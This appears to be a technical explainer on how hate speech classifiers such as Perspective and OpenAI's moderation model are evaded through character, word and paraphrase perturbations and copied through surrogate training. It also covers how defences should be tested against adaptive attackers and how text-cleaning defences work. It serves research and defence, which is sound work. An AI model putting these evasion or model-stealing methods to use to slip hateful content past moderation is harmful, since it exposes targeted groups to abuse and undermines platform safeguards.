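# Defending hate speech classifiers against evasion and model stealing

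## How hate speech classifiers are evaded and copied

A hate speech classifier is a model that scores a text for hatefulness or toxicity and flags it when the score reaches a threshold. Researchers also call these classifiers "detectors". Social networks and newspapers run them on posts and comments because moderators cannot read everything. They may remove a flagged post at once or send it to a human reviewer. Developers of large language models also run these classifiers on training data and on the text their models produce.

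People attack hate speech classifiers in two ways. In an evasion attack, someone alters a hateful text so that the classifier doesn't flag it but human readers still find it hateful. In model stealing, also called model extraction, someone sends the classifier many texts, records its outputs and trains a copy on them. Attackers usually use the copy to prepare for evasion, since they can test wordings on it without anyone seeing or counting their attempts.

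### From text to verdict

The classifier first splits a text into characters, fragments of words or whole words. Most current models then replace each of these units with an embedding, a list of numbers, so that units with similar meanings get similar numbers. Older models instead count short runs of characters or words. The model combines these embeddings or counts into a single number, usually between 0 and 1.

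Developers train the model on texts that people have already labelled. The best known classifier of this kind is Perspective, from Google and its unit Jigsaw. Its developers collected millions of comments from publishers and asked panels of ten people to rate them on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy", according to *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017). A score of 0.7 means that about 7 in 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic, according to *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025).

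The classifier's operator picks a threshold T and flags a text x when its score s(x) is at least T. Lowering T catches more hateful texts but also flags more harmless ones. The true positive rate is the share of hateful texts that are flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that are flagged. Clean accuracy is the share of correct verdicts on texts that nobody has altered to evade the classifier, so a classifier can have high clean accuracy and still be easy to evade.

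How much an outsider can learn about a classifier depends on how it is deployed. Some classifiers are public APIs, which any registered developer can call from a program. OpenAI's reference page *Moderations* says that the company's classifier returns a flagged-or-not verdict, the categories of harm, and a score for each category. When a classifier runs inside a platform, the person posting sees only whether the post stays up, perhaps after a delay and perhaps after a human moderator has overruled the classifier. If a change to a text lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.6, an attacker who sees the score knows to make more changes like it, while an attacker on the platform sees the post removed both times.

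Both of these attackers have black-box access, which means they see only the model's answers. An attacker with white-box access also sees the model's weights and its gradients, which show how a small change at any point in the input would change the score. Anyone who downloads an open model has white-box access to it.

### Characters, words and sentences

An attacker's change to a text is called a perturbation, and researchers classify perturbations by level. At the character level, the attacker changes the spelling of words but keeps them recognisable to readers. This works best against a model that has learned only whole words, because the model has not learned to associate unfamiliar strings with hatefulness. In early 2017, Hosseini and colleagues observed this effect in Perspective, which gave most misspelled and random words a score of about 34%.

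Word-level perturbations replace a word with a real word of similar meaning. A spelling corrector will not undo the change because the replacement is correctly spelled, and the classifier may give the replacement less weight than the original. In sentence-level perturbations, the attacker rewrites the whole text, typically by asking a language model to paraphrase it.

An evasion succeeds when s(x) ≥ T for the original text x, s(x′) < T for the altered text x′, and people still read x′ as hateful. The attack success rate is the share of originally caught texts that the classifier passes after the attack. It covers the two score conditions but not the condition about human readers, which someone has to check by hand. This omission matters because the rate can count altered texts that people no longer read as hateful.

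### Early attacks on Perspective

On 24 February 2017, shortly after Perspective became public, Hosseini and colleagues carried out the first published attack on it. They took nine phrases from Jigsaw's demonstration page, with toxicity scores of 79% to 91%, and altered the offensive words at the character level. The scores fell to between 2% and 20%. The researchers used only the scores and had no access to the model or its training data. Alterations that worked in one phrase tended to work in others, so an attacker could reuse them and avoid most of the effort.

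Nine hand-picked phrases are weak evidence for any rate, and these were ordinary insults more than hate speech. But when the team negated the insults, so that the phrases denied that anyone was stupid, Perspective still scored them at 65% to 84%. The model was responding to the presence of certain words, which explains why it missed disguised insults and also gave harmless sentences high scores.

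A year later the picture had changed, though not in the way a defender would hope. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, ran the altered phrases from 2017 through Perspective again and got scores from 0.38 to 0.94. Jigsaw had evidently updated the model. The team then tried a new attack, which combined a change to word boundaries with the addition of harmless text, and all nine phrases dropped to 0.37 or lower. Perspective's own label for scores under 0.40 was "unlikely to be considered toxic". So the update had dealt with the old texts and left the classifier open to a fresh attempt. (Trying old altered texts on a new model is a replay test; an adaptive attacker, by contrast, knows the defence and designs the attack against it.)

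Gröndahl and colleagues also attacked seven classifiers from the research literature. All seven performed worse, but how much worse depended on whether they worked on whole words or characters. Under the combined attack, the F1-scores of the five word-based models fell to 0.00 or 0.01, while those of the two character-based models fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of hateful texts a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

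Jigsaw moved Perspective to a new character-level model in 2022. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) still found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories, using a benchmark of toxic texts that earlier tests had missed.

### What an undefended classifier withstands

*HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the study to start from for usable baseline numbers. The researchers had six large language models write about 34 identity groups, labelled the output by hand and kept 7,838 texts, of which 3,641 were hateful. From eight classifiers they chose three as targets: Google's Perspective, OpenAI's Moderation, and TweetHate, an open model that its developers trained on tweets. These targets were "undefended" only in the sense that the researchers added no defences of their own, and any defences Google and OpenAI had already built in remained in place.

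On unaltered texts the three classifiers did reasonably well, with accuracy of 0.821 for Perspective, 0.852 for Moderation and 0.866 for TweetHate. They did worse on posts written by people, where their F1-scores were 0.679, 0.632 and 0.742. Profanity was a particular weakness. GPT-4 used it in 53% of its harmless texts, and Perspective wrongly flagged about 54% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with about 19% of GPT-3.5's. Lowering the threshold to stop evasion would risk adding to these false positives.

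Shen and colleagues ran five published attack methods on 120 hateful texts that all three target classifiers had flagged. The attacker could see only the classifiers' verdicts and scores. Each cell in the table below gives the results for Perspective, Moderation and TweetHate, in that order.

| Attack method | Level | Attack success rate | Average queries per text | Share still equally hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
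| DeepWordBug | character | 0.782 / 0.728 / 0.758 | 126 / 100 / 82 | 76.0% / 87.5% / 81.0% |
| TextBugger | character and word | 0.849 / 0.833 / 0.783 | 194 / 137 / 131 | 84.6% / 88.5% / 100.0% |
| PWWS | word | 0.933 / 0.903 / 0.883 | 504 / 456 / 457 | 71.4% / 83.3% / 76.9% |
| TextFooler | word | 0.966 / 0.974 / 0.975 | 329 / 222 / 207 | 73.3% / 92.6% / 85.7% |
| Paraphrase | sentence | 0.824 / 0.939 / 0.833 | 19 / 11 / 17 | 34.8% / 44.4% / 39.1% |

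The most effective method, TextFooler, got about 97% of the texts past every target while changing about one word in nine, but it needed many queries. Methods that change characters or words first measure how much each part of the text contributes to the score, then alter the parts that contribute most. According to Shen and colleagues, this measuring uses most of the queries. A paraphrasing attacker skips this step and asks for another version of the text, which is why it needs only 11 to 19 queries.

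Paraphrasing had a success rate of 0.824 against Perspective with 19 queries, but most of the paraphrases checked did not keep the original's hateful meaning and target group. For each attack and target classifier, the researchers sampled 30 texts and had three annotators check whether the altered version was still hateful and still aimed at the same group. For paraphrases tested on Perspective, 34.8% met both conditions (last column). Multiplying this by the success rate gives about 0.29 as the rate at which the attack produced text an attacker could use.

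That product is a rough estimate. With 30 texts or fewer, only 8 out of 23 rounds to 34.8%, so judging three or four texts differently would change the result noticeably. The estimate also applies to only one paraphraser, BLOOMZ-3B, which is a small language model. A more capable model might well keep more of the original meaning.

The same correction reverses the ranking of two versions of TextFooler. The words that influence these classifiers most are often the names of identity groups, so TextFooler tends to change them, and a text that no longer names its target may no longer be hate speech. Shen and colleagues therefore ran a restricted version that could not change those words. Its success rate against Perspective was lower, 0.852 instead of 0.966, but 95.4% of the checked results were still equally hateful. Multiplying each success rate by the share of checked results that stayed equally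 hateful gives about 0.71 for the unrestricted version and 0.81 for the restricted one, which makes the restricted version more dangerous. Comparing defences by attack success rate alone can reverse this ordering.

### Copying the classifier

Hundreds of near-identical queries for one post are easy to notice, and on a real platform they may hit a posting limit or get the attacker blocked. Model stealing avoids this problem by letting the attacker train a surrogate, a local copy of the target classifier, and use it to search for a version of the post that evades detection.

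Shen and colleagues used a balanced set of 7,282 texts from their own collection. They trained on 80% of it, about 5,800 texts with the target's answers attached, and kept the rest for testing. Each surrogate started from BERT or RoBERTa, two freely available language models with 109 and 125 million parameters. Training adjusted the surrogate to minimise

L = (1/n) Σ (H′(xₖ) − y′ₖ)²,

where y′ₖ is the target's answer to text xₖ and H′(xₖ) is the surrogate's. No human label enters this formula. The surrogate learns the target's mistakes along with its correct verdicts, which is what an attacker wants.

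The usual measure of a copy is agreement, the share of inputs on which surrogate and target give the same verdict. Agreement ranged from 93.3% to 95.5% across the three targets and two kinds of surrogate. Perspective was right on about 82% of the texts and its RoBERTa surrogate on about 84%. Two classifiers that accurate with independent errors would agree about 72% of the time, so 95.5% suggests that the surrogate copied much of the target's particular behaviour. However, the test texts came from the same language models and the same few prompts as the training queries, so agreement on ordinary people's posts could be a good deal lower.

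The defender's main concern is transfer, which is when a text altered to fool one model also fools another. Shen and colleagues ran TextFooler on the surrogates, where it succeeded 96% to 100% of the time, then sent each finished text once to the real target, where 21% to 50% succeeded. White-box attacks, which an attacker can run on a surrogate because its weights are on the attacker's own machine, succeeded against the target 21% to 51% of the time, so using gradients added little.

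Attacks thus succeed on the target far less often than one might expect from 95% agreement. This is probably because agreement is averaged over ordinary texts, most of which score far from the threshold. An attack stops as soon as the text scores below the surrogate's threshold, and two similar models are most likely to disagree on texts close to the threshold.

Even so, copying the classifier is more efficient for anyone who plans to post more than a little. A direct TextFooler attack on Perspective took 329 queries per text, while the copy took about 5,800 queries up front and one per text afterwards. Copying therefore takes fewer queries in total from around 18 texts onward, even if only successes are counted. It is also faster. Shen and colleagues measured 2.8 seconds to prepare a text on the surrogate, against 37.9 seconds for the direct attack.

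The highest transfer result, 0.496, came from the RoBERTa surrogate of TweetHate, while the BERT surrogate of the same classifier reached only 0.208. Shen and colleagues describe their surrogates as built differently from the targets, but they list RoBERTa as TweetHate's architecture, so in this pairing the attacker happened to start from the same base model as the target. An outsider attacking Google's or OpenAI's classifier cannot count on such a match. The two surrogates reached 0.471 and 0.378 for Perspective and 0.327 and 0.254 for Moderation, and these figures are a better guide to closed commercial systems.

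The same doubt applies to the study's most alarming result, that a RoBERTa surrogate of TweetHate trained on only 100 queries still produced texts that passed the target at a rate of 0.233. The rate was 0.471 with 4,000 queries and 0.496 with all of them. A model can learn only a limited amount from 100 labelled texts, and part of the 0.233 may arise because words that weigh heavily in one hate speech classifier weigh heavily in most. The result may therefore overstate how much of a classifier can be stolen with 100 queries. A comparison with a surrogate trained on public hate speech data, without querying the target, would separate the two effects. TweetHate is also free to download, so a real attacker would have no reason to copy it.

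### The replication of September 2026

In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated both the evasion and the copying experiments on three sets of 120 texts: the set Shen and colleagues used, a new random sample from the same collection, and texts from a new collection partly written by more recent language models. OpenAI had by then replaced its text-moderation model with omni-moderation, so they attacked omni-moderation instead.

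The results were similar on the original texts. TextFooler again reached 0.966 on Perspective and 0.975 on TweetHate, most other rates changed by about a percentage point, and the ranking of the attacks stayed almost the same (a rank correlation of 0.96). Copying also worked again, with agreement between 0.922 and 0.951. Transfer from the surrogates ranged from 0.20 to 0.60, with the highest rate again coming from the RoBERTa copy of TweetHate.

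Attack success was 0.062 lower on the fresh sample, averaged across twelve pairings of attack and classifier. Becker and colleagues trace the difference to how the original 120 texts were selected. Shen and colleagues had counted a text as flagged by text-moderation if it scored at least 0.055, but judged the attacks on that model with a threshold of 0.37. Six of the 120 texts scored below the higher threshold before anyone altered them, and others were presumably only just above it. The original sample also contained too few texts from jailbroken language models, which are models tricked into ignoring their safety training. These texts made up 83% of the sample instead of 95%.

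This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The six texts probably did not inflate the attack success rate. Shen and colleagues' figure of 0.974 for TextFooler on Moderation matches 111 successes out of 114 and no whole number out of 120, which suggests that they excluded those six. The drop of 0.062 is also an average over Perspective and TweetHate, whose thresholds had no such mismatch. Borderline texts may be easier to push past any classifier, or two samples of 120 may differ by chance, which Becker and colleagues allow for. Whatever the cause, a drop of five or six points in attack success on a sample of this size is weak evidence that a defence works, since a new sample of texts produced a similar drop with no defence.

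The replication also makes the correction for lost meaning less certain. Becker and colleagues checked ten altered texts for each combination of attack and target. Among paraphrases against Perspective, 30% were still equally hateful, close to the original study's 34.8%. Against TweetHate, 80% were, compared with 39.1% in the original study. With so few texts, neither result is very reliable, and the estimate of 0.29 should be applied only to Perspective, not used as a general discount on paraphrasing.

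On the same 120 texts, OpenAI's newer moderation model did somewhat better than the older one. Attack success rates differed by about 5 percentage points on average, nearly always in the newer model's favour. The exception was unrestricted TextFooler, whose success rate rose from 97.4% to 99.1%, though it often succeeded by altering the words that name the targeted group. The restricted version's rate fell from 95.5% to 82.5%, a more informative comparison because the texts it produces nearly always remain hateful. Still, even the weakest attack, DeepWordBug, got 71% of the texts past the newer model, and 67% on the fresh sample.

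Some of the improvement may come from how it was measured. Becker and colleagues kept the threshold of 0.37 for the newer model, but the two models do not produce scores on the same scale. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes the newer scores as calibrated to reflect how likely the content is to match the category. The same threshold can therefore be stricter on one model than on the other, and a stricter threshold makes any classifier look more robust. A fair comparison would first set each model's threshold to give the same false positive rate.

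Becker and colleagues stayed within each service's free allowance, so their results give a realistic idea of what a rate limit does. Perspective accepted one request per second, and an average TextFooler attack took 321 seconds per text, compared with 38 seconds in the original study. This delay is a real nuisance for someone who wants to flood a site, but the rate limit does much less to prevent copying. At one request per second, the 5,800 queries for a surrogate take a little over an hour and a half, and after that the limit hardly matters.

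### Which services remain

Perspective is still running as of October 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for new access and larger quotas in February, and it offers no direct help with moving to another tool. It says it is ending the service because AI capabilities have evolved and there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

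Perspective's closure affects research as well as moderation. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats Perspective as measurement infrastructure. In research on evasion, it has been the one commercial target that independent teams attacked in 2017, 2018, 2025 and 2026. From January, nobody outside the company will be able to rerun those attacks or test a new defence on the same system. Perspective was never a very stable reference, because Jigsaw could change the model without notice, and Becker and colleagues could not tell whether it had done so between the 2025 study and their own.

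OpenAI still offers its moderation endpoint free of charge, for text and images, and suggests that developers use the results to filter content, send requests for review, or intervene with accounts that submit flagged content. OpenAI built the current model, omni-moderation, on GPT-4o. The company marks a snapshot of the older text-moderation model as deprecated, so figures for that model, including the 0.974 from 2025, describe a system being phased out. Shen and colleagues sent their findings to OpenAI and Jigsaw before publication, and both acknowledged them.

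## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Anyone who adds a defence to a hate speech classifier needs to know how well it will withstand attacks that nobody has made yet. The easiest check is a replay test, which runs the new classifier on altered texts that fooled the old one. Many published defences have been evaluated this way. But a classifier will do well on a replay test after almost any change, including changes that give no protection.

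### Why old attacks stop working

In an invented example, a classifier catches 900 of 1,000 hateful texts, and an attack gets 810 of those 900 past it, a success rate of 0.90. The developers add a defence and replay the 810 altered texts. The defended model catches 600 of them, so the defence seems to have stopped 74% of the attack. Then a colleague runs the attack again from the start, searching for wordings that fool the defended model. That model catches 880 of the original 1,000 texts, and the attack gets 700 of those 880 past it, a success rate of 0.795, which is only 12% lower than before.

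The search left the 810 texts just below one particular model's threshold, as happens with texts made on a surrogate. Any shift in that boundary can cause many of them to be flagged again, even if the new model is no harder to fool.

Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, showed that testing a model on texts altered to fool an earlier version can make it look well defended when no defence has been added. They trained BERT to tell positive from negative film reviews and attacked it with TextFooler, the word-level attack that did best in HateBench. Accuracy fell to 3.48%. They then retrained the model on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The retrained model classified 76.64% of the old altered reviews correctly, but only 1.64% (8 of 488) under a fresh attack.

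The mechanism doesn't depend on the topic, so it should apply to hate speech as well as film reviews. Perspective followed the same pattern when its 2018 version caught the altered phrases from 2017 but missed newly altered ones. Some authors hadn't stated which test they ran, so Si and colleagues had to email them to ask.

A replay test measures only how far an attacker gets with an outdated copy of the classifier. *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention* (2023) applies this test to a defence that randomly varies the model's computation. Of the TextFooler texts that had fooled the plain model, 33.48% also fooled the defended one, compared with 46.56% for a model with ordinary dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Most of the improvement was therefore achievable with ordinary dropout.

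### The record of published defences

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new attack, much as they would need new test data after tuning a model on the old data.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call tests against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". They argue that researchers tuned every existing attack against existing defences, so a new defence may defeat these attacks by accident. Even when the attacks fail, altered texts or images that would fool the model still exist, and a better search could find them.

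*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how attacks tailored to each defence evaded ten proposed methods for detecting altered inputs, then broke seven of the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and then all thirteen in a set from 2018 to 2020.

The thirteen defences examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) are the most worrying, because almost all of their authors had already run adaptive tests, which almost nobody did in 2017. The paper's attacks still reduced the accuracy of every defence substantially below what had been reported. Often the original tests had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the original papers and used well-known tools. Readers therefore still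 need to check how thorough a paper's adaptive tests were.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to hate speech. These defences mostly protected image classifiers, and the attackers had white-box access and could adjust pixels by tiny amounts. Someone rewording a post can only change whole characters or words, and usually sees only the classifier's answers. Tramèr and colleagues also chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen is little evidence of how the next text defence will perform.

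There is less evidence on text, but it points the same way. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied models that rank search results or rate language models' answers, and found that models trained to resist one attack often failed to resist others. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) re-examines models that detect tampering in text. It describes an attack that makes the detector report tampering while the classifier still labels the text correctly, which gives moderators reason to distrust the detector. Yet *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that much academic work on prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in text a language model reads, still relies on non-adaptive attacks.

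Defences against model stealing also need to be tested against attackers who know them. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey of model stealing by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), concludes that attackers can fool many of these defences and that others work only under specific conditions. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) reports that adapted attacks have bypassed Blacklight, a leading detector of suspicious query sequences.

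### What the attacker knows, sees and may spend

A proper test starts with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, nobody can say whether a successful attack refutes the developers' claim or falls outside it.

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule known in cryptography as Kerckhoffs' principle. Developers may keep a small secret if they can easily replace it and attackers can't extract it by querying. Random numbers generated afresh for each query meet both conditions, but a hidden list of forbidden words probably doesn't, because anyone can find its entries by testing words in posts.

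The threat model should also state whether the attacker sees scores, bare verdicts or only whether a post stays up.

Tamber and colleagues report that models can look misleadingly robust when the attacker's query budget is small. Their attacks scored 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps, or up to about 131,000 candidates for a single text, far more than the attacks in HateBench needed. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) compares a genetic search, which breeds altered texts over many generations, with two other attacks. The genetic search used nearly twice as many queries as one and six to eight times as many as the other. It lowered accuracy further than both, though its texts were slightly less similar to the originals.

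No budget is right for every case, but Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to check whether a given budget was too small. If the success rate rises, the original figure partly depended on when the attacker stopped.

A plain count of queries also treats them all as equally expensive. On a platform, a query that the classifier flags is a removed post and perhaps a step towards suspension. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore write the attacker's cost as

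cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged the number that the classifier flags, c₀ the small cost of any query and c_flagged the much larger extra cost of a flagged one. In their experiments on images, between 50% and 84% of the queries in existing attacks were flagged.

The share of queries that get flagged may well be higher for text, since attacks like TextFooler start from a text the classifier catches and stop at the first version that passes. If a platform suspended accounts after five removed posts, 300 flagged queries would use up 60 accounts for one text. On a public API that returns scores to any developer, the same 300 queries might cost nothing.

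Attackers can adapt to this too. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned the image attacks and cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, in some cases by making far more unflagged ones. They recommend reporting the totals for both flagged and unflagged queries, so that readers can decide how much weight to give each.

### Attacking the defended model

Before any attack, the tester measures clean accuracy with and without the defence, after setting both thresholds to give the same false positive rate.

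The next step is to run a fresh attack, preferably several of different kinds. The fairest way to combine their results is to count a text as lost if any attack succeeds on it. Suppose two attacks each succeed on half the texts. An attacker who tries both will succeed on 50% of the texts if the two halves are the same and 100% if they don't overlap, but the separate averages are 50% in both cases.

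*DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions about text and images, counts this way and adds two controls. One sends the unchanged input eight times, and the other tries four ordinary paraphrases made without feedback from the target model. The first control matters for defences that use randomness, because an unchanged hateful text may pass on a later try.

The tester then attacks the defence itself. If the developers clean the text before classifying it, the search has to run on the whole system, including the cleaning step. If they add a detector for tampering, an altered text counts as a success only when it gets past both the detector and the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues advise concentrating on the one or two components that a complicated defence depends on most. For randomised defences, Carlini and colleagues suggest attacking with the randomness fixed first.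 If the attack fails even then, it is probably faulty, and its failure is not evidence that the defence works.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, give the clearest example in text of why this step matters. A two-way classifier computes a raw value z and turns it into a score,

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)),

where T is a constant called the temperature. With a very small T, nearly every score comes out close to 0 or 1. The verdict at a threshold of 0.5 depends only on whether z is positive, so changing T changes no verdict on any text, and exactly the same altered texts fool the model before and after.

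Yet when Raina and colleagues made a film-review classifier's scores extreme in this way, its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.82% to 54.35%. The attack finds the words that matter by tracking how the score changes, and it now barely did. Most of the gain disappeared once they rescaled the scores for the attacker. Developers can also produce extreme scores by accident, as happened with one of the adversarial training methods in the study. Testers who own the model can avoid the problem by giving z directly to the attack.

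### Checking the texts and counting the results

People then have to read the altered texts and check that they are still hateful, as HateBench's annotators did.

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a much larger check on nine word-level attacks, with 378 people and more than 3,000 reviews. Participants gave 28.14% of the altered texts a different label from the original's. They also mislabelled about 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for roughly 17 points of the 28.14%. People chose the right label 85.9% of the time for TextFooler, but only 55.4% of the time for two other attacks, which is barely better than guessing.

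This check can also favour the defence. An attack on a stronger model often has to change more of the text. When Si and colleagues attacked one of their defended models, they replaced about 60% of the words on average, compared with 37% for the undefended model. After that many replacements, some of the texts counted as successes have probably lost their original meaning, so the raw success rate understates the defence's effect. Testers should therefore have people read samples from both models, and the samples shouldn't be tiny. If 80% of a sample is still hateful, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 30 texts and 8 with 100.

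Authors report the outcome in two ways that are easy to confuse. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, set out the difference. The attack success rate covers only texts that the classifier got right before the attack. After-attack accuracy covers the whole test set, including texts it got wrong from the start. If the attacker tries every text that the classifier got right, then

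after-attack accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

Chai and colleagues cite a result in which a character-level attack cut a hate speech classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%. The attack success rate, which is the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy, was about 0.86.

Neither figure is enough alone. In the invented example, the undefended model still caught 90 of the 1,000 hateful texts after the attack, and the defended one caught 180. A third model that caught only 700 before the attack and lost 520 of them would also end up catching 180. Its attack success rate would be 0.743, better than the defended model's 0.795, but only because it had missed the borderline texts before the attack.

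After-attack accuracy is a weaker measure if the tester also attacks harmless texts in the test set, because nobody trying to spread hate needs to get a harmless post flagged. The share of all hateful texts that the classifier still catches after the attack is more useful.

The last thing to check is false positives, where the overall rate can hide harm to one group. To use invented numbers again, if a defence raises false positives among 10,000 harmless posts from 500 to 550, the overall rate rises only from 5% to 5.5%. But if all 50 extra errors are among the 500 posts that mention one minority, and 50 of those posts were already misclassified, the rate for that group doubles from 10% to 20%. This is a real risk for hate speech classifiers because the names of identity groups already weigh heavily in their scores, and training a model to give other words less weight may make those names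 count even more. For defences that reject suspicious texts outright, Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting true positives against false positives at all thresholds, because a single threshold can be chosen to make the defence look good.

### Are real users this capable?

Some security researchers think worst-case testing is excessive. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports their slogan, "Real attackers don't compute gradients". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that intruders on computer networks do better by making simple changes blindly, and that resource-intensive defences bring little benefit there. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks and identifies problems with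 them, including that academics carried out some of them without malicious intent.

Attackers may not use gradients, but this matters less for hate speech classifiers than for network intrusion systems. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that attackers may not use them and assumes they would try random changes and keep the best. TextFooler evaded Perspective using only its scores. Anyone can test a platform's classifier by posting, whereas network intrusion systems aren't built for outsiders to query. One person who finds an alteration that works can also tell everyone else, so most users don't need to find one themselves.

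The objection is stronger when it concerns effort. Few people will make 300 attempts to get one insult published, and a platform may reasonably care most about those who make three, so it makes sense to test with few attempts as well as many. Even an attacker who makes few attempts may know the defence, because that knowledge spreads and takes little effort to use. A good evaluation would therefore attack the defended system and report success after one attempt, ten attempts and several hundred. A defence that holds for ten attempts and fails at 300 could be well worth having on a platform that suspends accounts, but nearly worthless on an open API.

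### Reading a defence paper

Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on their checklist, which is much longer than the list of questions below. These questions are likewise better for finding weaknesses in a claim than for proving it.

- Did the authors create new altered texts against the defended model? If they don't make this clear, treat the result as a replay test.
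- Did the attack run on the whole system, and did anyone design it to beat the new component in particular?
- How many queries could the attacker make, how many of them did the classifier flag, and did the attacker see scores? Does success keep rising when the budget doubles?
- Did the authors test with attacks that they hadn't used in training?
- Do they give counts, so that a reader can work out both the attack success rate and the share of all hateful texts still caught?
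- How many altered texts did people read, and how many were still hateful?
- What happened to false positives, overall and for harmless posts about each group?
- Has an independent team attacked the defence, or could one do so with the published code and model? In 2019 Carlini and colleagues counted about one re-evaluation for every ten papers proposing a defence, so the answer will often be that nobody has tried.

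## Cleaning the text and reading it character by character

An operator can correct misspellings before the classifier scores a text, or use a classifier that reads text character by character and so depends less on exact spelling. Both defences work fairly well against random alterations but much worse when an attacker searches for the most damaging alteration.

### What a misspelling does to a model

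Suppose someone swaps two letters in "beautiful" and writes "beuatiful". The misspelling isn't in the vocabulary of a model that uses a fixed list of whole words, so the model replaces it with the placeholder it uses for every unknown word and can't apply what it learned about "beautiful".

BERT and most current models use word pieces instead. Their tokeniser, the program that cuts up the text, keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into fragments. It might split "beuatiful" into "be", "ua", "ti" and "ful", none of which means much alone. *Broken-Token* (2025) uses this weakness to detect disguised prompts to language models, by flagging text with unusually few characters per fragment. Rare names and text in poorly covered languages also break into short fragments, so the method would probably need a different threshold for each language.

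### A cleaning pipeline, step by step

**Unicode normalisation.** Unicode gives every character a number, and it often allows several encodings of the same visible text. For example, é can be one character, or an e followed by a separate accent. *Data interference* (2025) describes four standard normalisation forms, which differ in how they combine or split such sequences. Two of them also turn stylistic variants, such as full-width letters, into plain ones. This does little harm beyond turning "m²" into "m2". Some pipelines also delete accents, including the one in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a study of detecting AI-written text. In Spanish, this changes "año" (year) into "ano" (anus).

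**Look-alike characters.** The Latin and Cyrillic letters "a" look the same, but normalisation doesn't merge them because Unicode treats them as different letters. Developers therefore need a table that maps each look-alike to its plain counterpart. If they apply the table to a Russian post, it replaces only some of the letters in a word, creating the mixture of scripts it was supposed to remove. Converting only words that already mix scripts avoids most of this damage. A similar table can turn digits back into letters, but it has to leave real numbers and web addresses unchanged.

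**Invisible characters.** The pipeline in *DeBERTa-ConPara* removes every character that Unicode classes as formatting, including zero-width characters and marks that set the direction of writing. Persian spelling needs one of these characters to keep certain letters from joining. The rainbow flag emoji needs another to join a white flag and a rainbow. Without it, the classifier receives two separate emoji and may miss which group the post is about.

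**Word boundaries.** The cleaner rejoins split words and separates words that have been run together. *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025) proposes treating underscores as spaces, but notes that this would wrongly split text with intentional underscores. Rejoining single letters can also merge a person's initials into a word.

Spelling correction can do the most damage of any cleaning step because it relies on guessing what the writer meant. A corrector may replace an unfamiliar surname with a common word, or change a dialect spelling into a standard word with another meaning. Some communities also respell a slur when they reclaim it among themselves. Restoring the dictionary spelling removes the sign that the word is reclaimed, so a friendly post may be flagged.

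Developers must also decide whether to clean the training data. *DeBERTa-ConPara* reports that cleaning it removed altered examples the model could have learned from, so the final version trains on raw text and cleans only the text it scores. This approach makes sense when the training data contains altered text. It may not suit a heavy spelling corrector, because the corrected text may look unlike anything in the raw training data.

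Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested a cleaner of this kind in front of a Polish safety classifier. It replaces look-alike characters, repairs spacing, shortens repeated letters and turns digits back into letters. They tried six alterations on 520 prompts and averaged the classifier's F1-scores over five categories of harm, including hate. The average was 0.496 on unaltered prompts, 0.405 on altered ones and 0.473 after cleaning. The cleaner completely reversed look-alike characters, but it recovered only about half of the loss from a heavy combination of alterations, raising the score from 0.343 to 0.426.

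These results are weak evidence about hate speech because 97% of the 520 prompts concerned crime, and they provide no evidence about false positives because all the prompts were harmful. The classifier was also trained on three of the six alterations. Górski and colleagues say that the cleaner reverses changes they made themselves, and that they did not test an adaptive attacker.

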